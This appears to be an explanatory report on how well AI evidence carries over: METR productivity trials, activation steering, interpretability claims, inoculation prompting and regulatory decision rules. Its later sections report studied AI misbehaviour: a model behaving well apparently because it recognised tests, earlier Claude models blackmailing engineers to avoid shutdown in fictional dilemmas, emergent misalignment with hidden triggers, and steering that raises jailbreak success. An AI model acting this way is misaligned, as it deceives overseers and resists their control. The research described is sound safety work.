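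Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, cites this as a case of similar programmes giving different results in similar environments. Both versions ran at the same time and in the same parts of the country, so location can't easily explain the difference. Bold and colleagues attributed it to weak implementation and to political opposition, which grew as the programme expanded. Opponents have little reason to organise against a small pilot, so researchers may never see the effect of their opposition.

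The closest AI equivalent is a safeguard that depends on people. A developer might show in a pilot that trained reviewers catch most of an assistant's errors. If a law then requires every hospital to appoint reviewers, some hospitals will give the job to whoever is available, trained or not. Patients at those hospitals would not get the safeguard that was tested in the pilot, even though it has the same name.

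Wide adoption can change an effect even when everyone carries out the measure properly. Suppose ten programmers each submit 10 changes a week, and their reviewers can check 105 a week. If one programmer starts using AI and submits 13, the reviewers can check all 103, and that programmer's finished output rises by 30%. If all ten use AI, they submit 130 changes, but the reviewers can still check only 105, so the team's finished output rises by 5%.

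A randomised trial inside the team could miss the delay in review. Suppose five programmers use AI and submit 65 changes, while the others submit 50. The reviewers can check only 105 of these 115 changes. If they favour neither group, each group finishes about 91% of what it submits, and the trial would measure a 30% gain for the AI group. That figure is correct for the difference between the groups, but it doesn't reflect the delay, which affects both groups equally.

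Something similar seems to have happened in real companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) draws on records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools early with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms introduced AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly.

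The estimates rule out an increase in output above 12%, but a smaller gain remains possible. The firms also weren't assigned at random, and the method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton checked whether tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a gain, and found no sign that they had.

Review appears to be the main obstacle. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49% after firms introduced agents, and reviewers left 35% more comments on each change. Firms responded by involving 14% more of their employees in review. AI left about 23% of review comments, so people still did most of the reviewing. If AI did more of it, the gains in finished software could become much larger.

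### METR's developer trials

The evaluation group METR ran a trial on the same subject, and its result went out of date in less than a year. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

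The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with an interval from +2% to +39%. They had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of the causes were specific to these projects and developers, so the researchers warned that AI might well help in other settings, and that later models might speed up work in the setting they studied.

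Even with the same models, another trial could easily have come out differently. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates that the average effect might range from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase if AI's effects varied between studies as much as those in economic trials do. With the variation typical of medical trials, the range is from about a 37% cut to a 132% increase.

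These ranges depend heavily on the borrowed figures, because a single study cannot show how much results vary between studies. The economic figures come from only six collections of trials. Even so, the ranges are a better guide to another workplace than METR's own interval, which does not include that variation.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

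| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | February 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI saved time. But a shift as large as the one from +19% to −18% would occur by chance only about one time in forty if the two estimates were independent. However, only ten of the original developers came back, and they may have differed from the six who didn't.

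METR considered the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Those who did take part were also more selective about which tasks they submitted. In a survey, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

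Keeping a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of them take 95 minutes each and two take 20 minutes each. AI reduces the total from 1,000 minutes to 800, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

The lower pay probably also discouraged some people from taking part, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken. METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

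Both the effect and the people METR could study changed between the two trials. The second trial could estimate the effect only for developers who would still work without AI, on tasks they were willing to do by hand. Recruiting more developers like these or reweighting the sample would not help, because the keenest users and their tasks best suited to AI were missing from the data. METR suggested shorter experiments and higher pay, which might bring some of them back.

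METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because AI encourages people to do jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart that the project doesn't really need.

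METR had good reason to doubt these answers, because developers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

METR's latest experiment compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published November 30, 2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

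Everyone in the pilot had AI and the same task, so nobody had a reason to stay away or hold work back. But unlike the earlier trials, the pilot compares two models on one task, so it can't be combined with the 2025 results to calculate how much faster developers now work with AI than without it.

### Where AI differs from development programmes

Past development programs give some reason to expect that a measure will have a smaller effect when others adopt it than it had in an enthusiastic pilot. For AI, the size of that risk depends on what the measure consists of. A ministry can't reproduce a charity's management in every school, but a software company can give every user the same warning overnight. The problem that Bold and colleagues found in Kenya is therefore less likely to affect a safeguard built into a product than a rule about human reviewers.

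When millions of people use the same AI model, a safeguard that fails on a certain kind of request can fail for all of them at once. A mistake in one village's programme may not occur in the next village if the programme varies between them.

AI findings also seem to age much faster. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This is an internal estimate, and a higher success rate on tasks doesn't translate directly into faster research. Still, a trial that tested the March agents and was published in October would have described agents about half as successful on these tasks as those then in use.

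For fertility, a neighbouring country's recent result was often a better guide than a country's own old one. A company might likewise learn more from a recent trial of a rival's assistant than from a two-year-old trial of its own. The analogy is loose, because two assistants can differ in ways that neighbouring countries don't, but the older trial's age should still count heavily against it.

AI developers can repeat many tests more cheaply than development economists can. A company can run the same 500 prompts on each new model, and can often randomise a small change among its users every few months. If it can measure the effect of an update directly, it doesn't have to predict that effect from old results. But METR expects trials that require people to work without AI to become more expensive as unaided work takes longer relative to work with AI.

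Development researchers can usually find villages that don't yet have a programme, but people willing to work without AI are becoming harder to find, so researchers may have only a short time to make some comparisons. A company introducing a safeguard can create a comparison group by leaving a small random group of users without it from the start, if that is safe. If it waits until everyone relies on the safeguard, it may be unable to find one.

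## Carrying over findings from experiments inside a model

A researcher can run a prompt through a language model, change something inside the model and run the identical prompt again, whereas no trial could observe the same office worker both with and without the warning in the same four weeks. If the model always picks its most likely next word, any difference between the two answers must come from the change. Internal validity is therefore easier to achieve than in a trial on people, and it is harder to establish how far the result extends.

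Suppose the company behind the office assistant finds an internal change that makes the model hedge doubtful figures, so the screen doesn't have to show a warning. The change works on 500 test questions, and the company wants to apply it to every customer request.

### Four ways to change a model from the inside

A language model splits text into words and word fragments, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They differ for every prompt, while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same unless someone retrains or edits the model.

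Ablation removes one component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. If the model then stops hedging, the component mattered for hedging on those prompts.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might hedge when asked about a smudged invoice but not when asked about a clear one. A researcher could then copy one layer's activations from the smudged-invoice run into the clear-invoice run. If the model now hedges about the clear invoice, those activations were enough to cause hedging in that run.

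Steering adds the same list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations whatever the prompt. In a standard method called contrastive activation addition, researchers collect pairs of answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and average the differences between their activations:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

N is the number of pairs, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the answers with and without the behaviour. The developer then adds α × v to the activations at one layer while the model runs, where α is the strength. If activations had only two numbers, and two pairs gave differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the vector would be their average, (3, 0). Steering at strength 2 would add 6 to the first number and leave the second unchanged.

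Model editing alters the weights themselves, for example so that the model names a firm's new director instead of the old one.

All four methods give causal evidence, but only for the prompts, model and strength that the researchers tested. The result is usually an average over a set of prompts. If steering raises the share of hedged answers from 40% to 60% of the company's 500 questions, it may have added a hedge to 150 answers and removed one from 50. Those 50 could all be about tax, much as the office warning harmed one kind of user.

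The result is also specific to one model. The 2,017th number in one model's list has no particular connection to the 2,017th in another's, so researchers normally compute a new vector for each model. The best layer to steer also varies between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four open models of similar size. The method worked best at layers 11 to 16 of 32 in three of them, but at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in the fourth, Qwen2.5.

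A finding is also specific to the strength of the push. A push of a given size can be large at one layer and trivial at another, so Raj reports it as a share of the activations' usual size at that layer. Doubling the push may double the effect or garble the text. Ablation involves a similar choice, because setting a component to zero is a different intervention from setting it to its average.

### Three levels of causal claim

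Researchers often use the same words, such as "mechanism" or "circuit" (a group of components that together produce a behaviour), for findings of very different strength. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, which attackers try to bypass with prompts called jailbreaks.

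| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Researchers can read refusal off this layer | The model computes refusal in this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | A change here alters refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
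| Counterfactual | For one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on that run | The same change works on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. For example, a layer may predict refusal only because an earlier layer detected something else, such as alarming words, that affects both that layer and the refusal. Changing the layer directly would test whether it affects refusal.

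Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without much more controlled data. That seems too strict for a single run, since a researcher can change the activation, rerun the prompt and observe the result. Their view is more convincing for broad claims, such as that the model would not have refused without a certain component, because whether such a claim is true depends on what the researcher holds fixed while removing the component.

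Researchers often overstate a finding by treating a sufficient cause as a necessary one. If patching one layer makes the model hedge, the patch is sufficient in those runs, but the model might also hedge through a different mechanism. A developer who wants more hedging needs only a sufficient change, but one who wants to stop dangerous advice by disabling a component needs to know that nothing else in the model can produce it.

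Researchers also present one circuit as the only one. Braun's (2025) results with steering vectors are a good reason for caution about such claims. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so it would be odd to call any of them the only direction for a behaviour.

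Treating the tested prompts as if they were all prompts is the overstatement that matters most for a wide measure. A checklist by Joshi and colleagues would help researchers avoid it. They would state the exact quantity they measured, the level of their evidence and of their claim, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied, and where the finding stops applying. The company would then write: "Steering layer 14 of this version at strength 2 raised hedged answers from 40% to 60% on 500 English office questions."

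### How often the wording outruns the evidence

To see how common such overstatements are, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot review of 50 papers containing 186 claims. They compared the level of each claim's method with the level its wording implied. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (95% interval roughly 44% to 63%) had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. In 12.4%, the gap was two levels, typically because researchers had found only a correlation but wrote that the model "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

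The figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding with human oversight, and people checked the details of only 43 claims against the papers. When seven language models independently classified the same claims, the share they marked as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. The models' agreement on the level of the wording fell below the standard the researchers had set beforehand. The papers were not a formal sample either.

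The coding rules also favour finding gaps. They treated a claim that a model "may encode" something the same as a claim that it does, and they counted "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper later mentioned other circuits. Dropping the gaps that rested only on such conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. The review also placed "encodes" at the highest level, although the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association.

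Joshi and colleagues state that the review measures how readers could misread the wording, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are wrong. The review still gives developers a reason to look up the method behind a phrase like "this component controls refusal" before building a safeguard based on that claim.

### Whether success on well-chosen tasks is enough

Some researchers doubt that a developer needs much causal theory. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends judging methods by their success on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that people can often interpret. It tracked technical scores such as how accurately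 the parts reconstruct the original activations, but it learned more from practical tests. For example, it expected classifiers built on those parts to work better on unfamiliar data, though they mostly didn't.

The essay's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of prompts and only partially understood what was happening inside the model.

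Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. The Sonnet audit is open to this objection, because subtracting the vector might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind calls this problem a core difficulty of such work. The team also warns that a lie detector could catch every model that openly writes "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception, so it recommends that researchers try their methods on different data.

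The two sides ask for many of the same tests but disagree about whether theory can show in advance which ones a method will fail. Joshi and colleagues hope it can, perhaps through conditions like those behind the transport formula, but they list this as a question for future research. Until someone answers it, the pragmatic approach is the better guide for a developer, provided the tests resemble the traffic the change will affect. An audit also needs less evidence than a product change, because a faulty audit vector never reaches a customer.

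### Predicting whether steering will work

Testing takes a lot of resources, so a developer would like to know early whether a steering vector works well. Braun studied this with Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the training examples were more consistent with one another.

The two pairs in the earlier example had differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), which point in nearly the same direction. Two other pairs might have differences of (3, 9) and (3, −9), which also average to (3, 0), but neither difference points close to that average. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between each difference and the average, it is 0.95 for the first two pairs and 0.32 for the second two. Both sets give the same steering vector, but the second vector comes from examples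 with little in common, and Braun's results suggest trusting it less.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a related idea on 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They calculated the distance between the activations for the two kinds of answer, relative to the spread within each kind. They built the steering vectors from half of each dataset and used the other half to measure how steadily the model's preference shifted as the steering strength increased.

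Separation correlated with this steady response at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Across all six models, the correlation was 0.76, so separation accounts for a little over half of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction, good separation was associated with recovering that direction, which may explain why the measure works.

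The company can calculate both measures from its training examples before it steers the model. A low score is a good reason to collect better examples or try another method. A high score is weaker evidence, because Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions and didn't check whether steering made the model's writing worse. Their results are also correlational, so improving the score may not improve the steering.

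An effect that seems to confirm a vector may have little to do with the behaviour the vector is named after. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that carried the expert's suggestion into the model's later explanation of its answer.

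In one model, changing the activations along such a direction had a clear effect, larger than that of a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels, which held no information about what the expert had said, produced 61% to 76% of the effect. A comparison with random directions alone would not have shown this.

Shuffling the labels can support a result as well as undermine it. When Raj shuffled them, the resulting vectors had almost no effect, while vectors from the real labels shifted the probability of the chosen behaviour by an average of 12 percentage points. This control takes little work, so the company should run it before any of the broader tests.

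### Steering one behaviour and changing others

A steering vector can have its intended effect and also cause unintended changes. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited vectors made by contrastive activation addition and found that they reliably altered how often jailbreaks succeeded, with larger effects in larger models. The vectors interfered with the model's refusal of harmful requests and also made it refuse more harmless ones.

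This side effect may be fixable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering raised the success of every type of jailbreak tested, whichever behaviour the researchers were steering. They then trained a correction to the vectors to reduce this loss of safety. With the correction, general abilities such as mathematics and factual knowledge mostly stayed within a few percentage points of their level under ordinary steering.

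Worse, a steering vector from one narrow task might make a model misbehave broadly. Researchers already knew that training could cause this, which they call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Studies had disagreed about whether steering could have the same effect.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector derived from insecure code made Qwen3.5-27B give harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested, while the unsteered model almost never did. Vectors derived from narrow sets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice also had broad effects. These effects appeared in several model families, but their severity varied widely with the model's size and the layer steered.

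Cao and colleagues started from deliberately bad material, so the company's hedging vector is unlikely to have such a drastic effect. But a vector's name describes only the examples used to build it, so a hedging vector may change more than hedging. The company should therefore test how the steered model responds to harmful requests, even though these are unrelated to hedging.

### Tests before a change reaches all traffic

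The company should choose the layer and strength before testing and then keep them fixed. If it readjusts them after every failed test, it will eventually find settings that pass by luck. The table lists the tests in order for the invented hedging vector, and most of them also suit edits, ablations and further training.

| Test | What the company does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Asks each question in several other wordings | The model hedges a figure in one wording and states it flatly in another |
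| New formats | Replaces test questions with letters, tables, code and long conversations | The model picks the hedged option in a quiz but writes confident letters, or never finishes its answer |
| Unrelated tasks | Checks arithmetic, translation and refusal of harmful requests | Sums go wrong, or the model helps with something it used to refuse |
| Several strengths | Tries weaker and stronger settings | Hedging appears only where the text also gets worse |
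| Other versions | Repeats everything on the next release and on smaller models | The old vector does nothing, or changes the tone instead |
| Combination with other changes | Switches on everything that customers will actually get | Hedging vanishes when a vector for politeness is also on |

The first test is to paraphrase the question, because this takes little effort and simple changes to a model often fail it. Joshi and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues in which edited models returned to their old answers when the question was reworded. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have thought the model had learned the new fact.

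Raj's steering vectors came from two-choice questions and did not carry over consistently to free-form answers, which a language model graded on a scale from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, steering worked in both directions. The average score was 1.35 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. For hallucination, meaning made-up facts, the average was about 2.08 in both directions, compared with 1.86 without steering. A vector that reduced made-up facts in two-choice questions therefore seems to have slightly increased them in free-form answers. Some steered answers from one model also never ended.

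A test's format can also hide a serious problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 25% when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code. Tests should therefore include some formats that resemble the training data, even if customers rarely use them.

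A developer who checks an intervention's side effects on only a few tasks can easily miss damage to other abilities. Raj chose intervention strengths that seemed to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three general tests. But accuracy on school mathematics problems, which those tests didn't cover, fell by an average of about 10 points. That average is very uncertain because there were only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

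On new questions, the effect on behaviour also held up much better than the limit on damage. With damage limited to 1 point, Raj found a usable strength in 24 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. On new questions, 23 of these still changed the behaviour, but only 9 also met the damage limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed both checks. Some failures under the 1-point limit may reflect small samples rather than real damage. Still, the company should reserve more of its new test questions for side effects than for hedging.

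Testing an intervention at several strengths shows whether the result at the chosen strength is typical. Cao and colleagues found that harmful answers became more common as they increased the strength, then less common as the text became incoherent. Someone who tested only a high strength could have mistaken incoherent output for safe behavior.

Other versions of a model need their own tests because earlier training affects how a model responds to the same change. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about the values a model should have, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. Usually, a developer can carry over the procedure for making and testing a vector to a new release, but not the vector itself.

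The effects of combined changes are the hardest to predict. Joshi and colleagues report that model edits don't combine well, whereas researchers can add together some changes derived from whole training runs, and it isn't yet clear when steering vectors can be combined. Raj steered one behaviour and measured another in 1,176 tests. The similarity between the two behaviours' vectors weakly predicted which way the second behaviour would move (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted how far. Ten changes can be combined in more than a thousand ways, 45 of them pairs, so a company that uses that many should at least test the exact set it plans to release.

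Passing all six tests doesn't exclude rare failures. If none of 500 suitable prompts goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 in every million requests. This calculation assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of the traffic. If the company can't test such a sample, it could apply the vector only to the kinds of request it has tested.

### From small experiments to production training

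Inoculation prompting is a training method that went from small experiments to a production model within about a year. Developers use it when training data contain bad behaviour they can't fully remove, such as cheating on coding tasks. They add a sentence to the training prompts that permits or asks for the behaviour. The model then tends to learn the behaviour as a response to that sentence rather than as a general habit, so it should behave normally once the sentence is gone.

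The early experiments already revealed weaknesses. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that a single word could change how well the prompts worked. In models trained on insecure code, sentences mentioning "malice" prevented nearly all of the broader misbehaviour, while sentences mentioning only being "evil" were somewhat less effective. The suppressed behaviour was also fairly easy to bring back, even with an instruction to write secure code.

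Anthropic nevertheless used the method in production reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company found that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment. This was an important check because in production training, unlike in the small experiments, the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning first.

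Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether those two differences remove the weakness. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculating sentence, then put the same sentence in front of unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when it had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% when it had learned from its own. In the second case, similar or opposite sentences no longer set off the misbehaviour. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Written reasoning reduced the problem without removing it.

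In another of their experiments, inoculation left a hidden problem that was worse than the original one. Models trained on a small set of answers from Hitler's biography claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a certain format appeared in the prompt. After inoculation, most of them almost never made this claim unless the inoculating sentence was present, and then they made it in nearly all answers. A different inoculating sentence worked much better.

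None of this was production training, so Anthropic's models may not have such triggers. To find out, testers would need prompts that resemble the training. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the method potentially useful, since it often removes misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and can make it rarer on those that resemble the training.

Anthropic checked another method against situations unlike its training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which earlier models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, but Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in these tests. The company settled on training examples in which a user, rather than the model, faces the ethical dilemma, so the improvement had to carry over from advising people to the model's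 own conduct.

The researchers also followed several versions of a model through later reinforcement learning, and those that were better aligned at the start remained so. Developers can easily omit this check. In a separate project that used AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The audit of Sonnet 4.5 showed that a perfect score on a known test remains ambiguous. When Anthropic later investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including Claude Mythos 5, it found misalignment in real use that its pre-release audits had not revealed. Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident to a single cause in training. Such reasoning had become less common across its production models over time, and the company has some evidence that newer training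 environments are the reason.

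## Deciding whether to act when the evidence covers only part of the measure

Tests narrow the gap between what a study covers and what a measure covers, but they rarely close it. Decision-makers then have to choose whether to wait for more evidence, act only where they already have it, or act more widely and risk being wrong.

How much evidence is needed before going further depends on how serious each mistake would be and whether it could be undone. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* also considers who would bear the consequences and what alternatives the institution has, and for these reasons rejects any universal accuracy threshold.

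### A worked example

Suppose the office trial has convinced the regulator that the warning helps in offices, but nobody has tested it in hospitals or schools. The regulator could adopt a limited measure, which requires the warning only in offices, or a wide one, which requires it on every AI assistant.

Compared with doing nothing, the limited measure gains $4 million a year, whether or not the effect carries over to hospitals and schools. The wide measure gains the same $4 million in offices, plus another $6 million in hospitals and schools if the effect carries over, for a total of $10 million. If the effect doesn't carry over, people in hospitals and schools lose $10 million through wasted time and misplaced trust in figures without a warning, for a net loss of $6 million.

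If p is the chance that the effect carries over, the expected value of the wide measure (its average result, weighted by probability) is

10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6.

This is greater than 4 when 16p is greater than 10, so the wide measure is better on average only if p exceeds 62.5%. The regulator can get the same threshold by looking only at the extension. Extending the warning beyond offices risks losing 10 to gain 6, and 10 ÷ (10 + 6) is 62.5%.

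Now suppose wrong figures in hospitals can kill patients, so the wide measure would gain 100 if it worked. Its expected value is 100p − 6(1 − p) = 106p − 6, which exceeds 4 when p is above 10 ÷ 106, or about 9%. The regulator therefore needs much less evidence about hospitals to justify the wide measure, although it has no more than before.

The regulator doesn't have to know p precisely, only whether it is above the threshold. If one adviser puts it at 70% and another at 95%, both should support the wide measure in the original example, so the regulator doesn't need to settle their disagreement. If they say 40% and 70%, the disagreement matters, and further research could be worth paying for. With 100 at stake, even that disagreement wouldn't matter.

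### Minimax regret

Sometimes nobody can give an honest figure for p. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes two rules that don't need one. Maximin chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is how much less it achieves than the best available action would have achieved in the same circumstances.

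| Action | Regret if the effect carries over | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide measure | 10 − 10 = 0 | 4 − (−6) = 10 | 10 |
| Limited measure | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 10 − 0 = 10 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the regulator would therefore choose the limited measure. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of regret as compensation. If the regulator had to compensate everyone for the consequences of a wrong decision, the largest regret would be the most it could have to pay.

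Maximin also selects the limited measure here, since a certain gain of 4 is better than a possible loss of 6. The two rules give different answers if the wide measure could gain 100. The limited measure's largest regret is then 96 and the wide measure's is still 10, so minimax regret now favors the wide one. Maximin still selects the limited one, because it doesn't count the gain the regulator could miss.

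A serious weakness of minimax regret is that, with these options and only two possible states of the world, it gives the same answer as assuming that p is 50%. If a dozen hospital trials had raised p to 95%, the wide measure would have an expected value of 9.2, but someone using minimax regret would still choose the limited measure, which is worth 4, as long as failure remained possible. Opocher reports a similar complaint about the method in general, that its answers can depend on implausible worst cases. It's best kept for cases where the evidence doesn't favour either possibility.

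Opocher also points out that most work applying the method to policy assumes the people studied and the people affected come from the same population. That assumption rules out the problem of external validity from the start. A regulator who uses the method has to add the possibility that the effect doesn't carry over, because the standard formulas don't include it.

Manski shows that if the regulator can apply different measures in different regions, the minimax-regret choice is a mixture. Suppose gains and losses are proportional to the share f of the country that gets the wide measure. The regret is 6(1 − f) if the effect carries over and 10f if it doesn't. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at f = 37.5%. Some regions are then certain to get the worse measure, but the largest possible regret is 3.75, compared with 6 if no region gets the wide measure.

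### Why a fixed standard of proof is a poor rule

Many regulators and researchers use a simpler rule: act if a result is statistically significant. Manski objects that nothing justifies using the usual error rates to guide decisions. By convention, a trial has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real one, regardless of how much harm each mistake would do.

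Suppose the regulator runs a hospital trial with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, and adopts the wide measure only if the result is significant. Manski has proved that the average regret of such a rule over repeated trials is the chance of a mistake times the loss it causes. In the original example, the regret is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 if the warning doesn't work in hospitals and 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 if it does. Both are tolerable. With 100 at stake, the loss from a miss is 96, and the regret if the warning works rises to 0.20 × 96 = 19.2.

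The regulator could run the same trial and accept weaker results. If it allowed a 27% chance of a false alarm, the chance of a miss would fall to about 3%. The two regrets would be 2.7 and 2.9, so the larger regret would fall by 85% with no extra participants. That makes 27% the more careful choice here, even though it would be far too high an error rate for a medical journal.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Since the 1950s, several have argued that scientists can't set a standard of proof without judging how bad each error would be. Manski adds that a decision-maker doesn't have to accept or reject any hypothesis. The regulator can adopt the limited measure while still thinking it quite possible that the warning works everywhere.

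### Measures that a regulator can withdraw

The calculation so far covers a single decision, but regulators can often learn more and revise their decisions. Suppose the regulator chooses again after a year and knows by then whether the effect carries over.

If it starts with the limited measure, it gains 4 in the first year. In the second year it moves to the wide measure if the effect carries over, and otherwise stays where it is. Its total is 14 or 8. If it starts with the wide measure and the effect carries over, its total is 20. If the effect doesn't carry over, it loses 6, withdraws to the limited measure and gains 4, for a total of −2. Starting wide is better when

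20p − 2(1 − p) > 14p + 8(1 − p),

which simplifies to 16p > 10, so the threshold is again 62.5%.

If the regulator can't withdraw the wide measure, it loses 6 in both years when the effect doesn't carry over. The condition becomes

20p − 12(1 − p) > 14p + 8(1 − p),

or 26p > 20, and the threshold rises to about 77%. A wrong decision to go wide now costs 20 instead of 10, while a wrong decision to be cautious still costs only 6.

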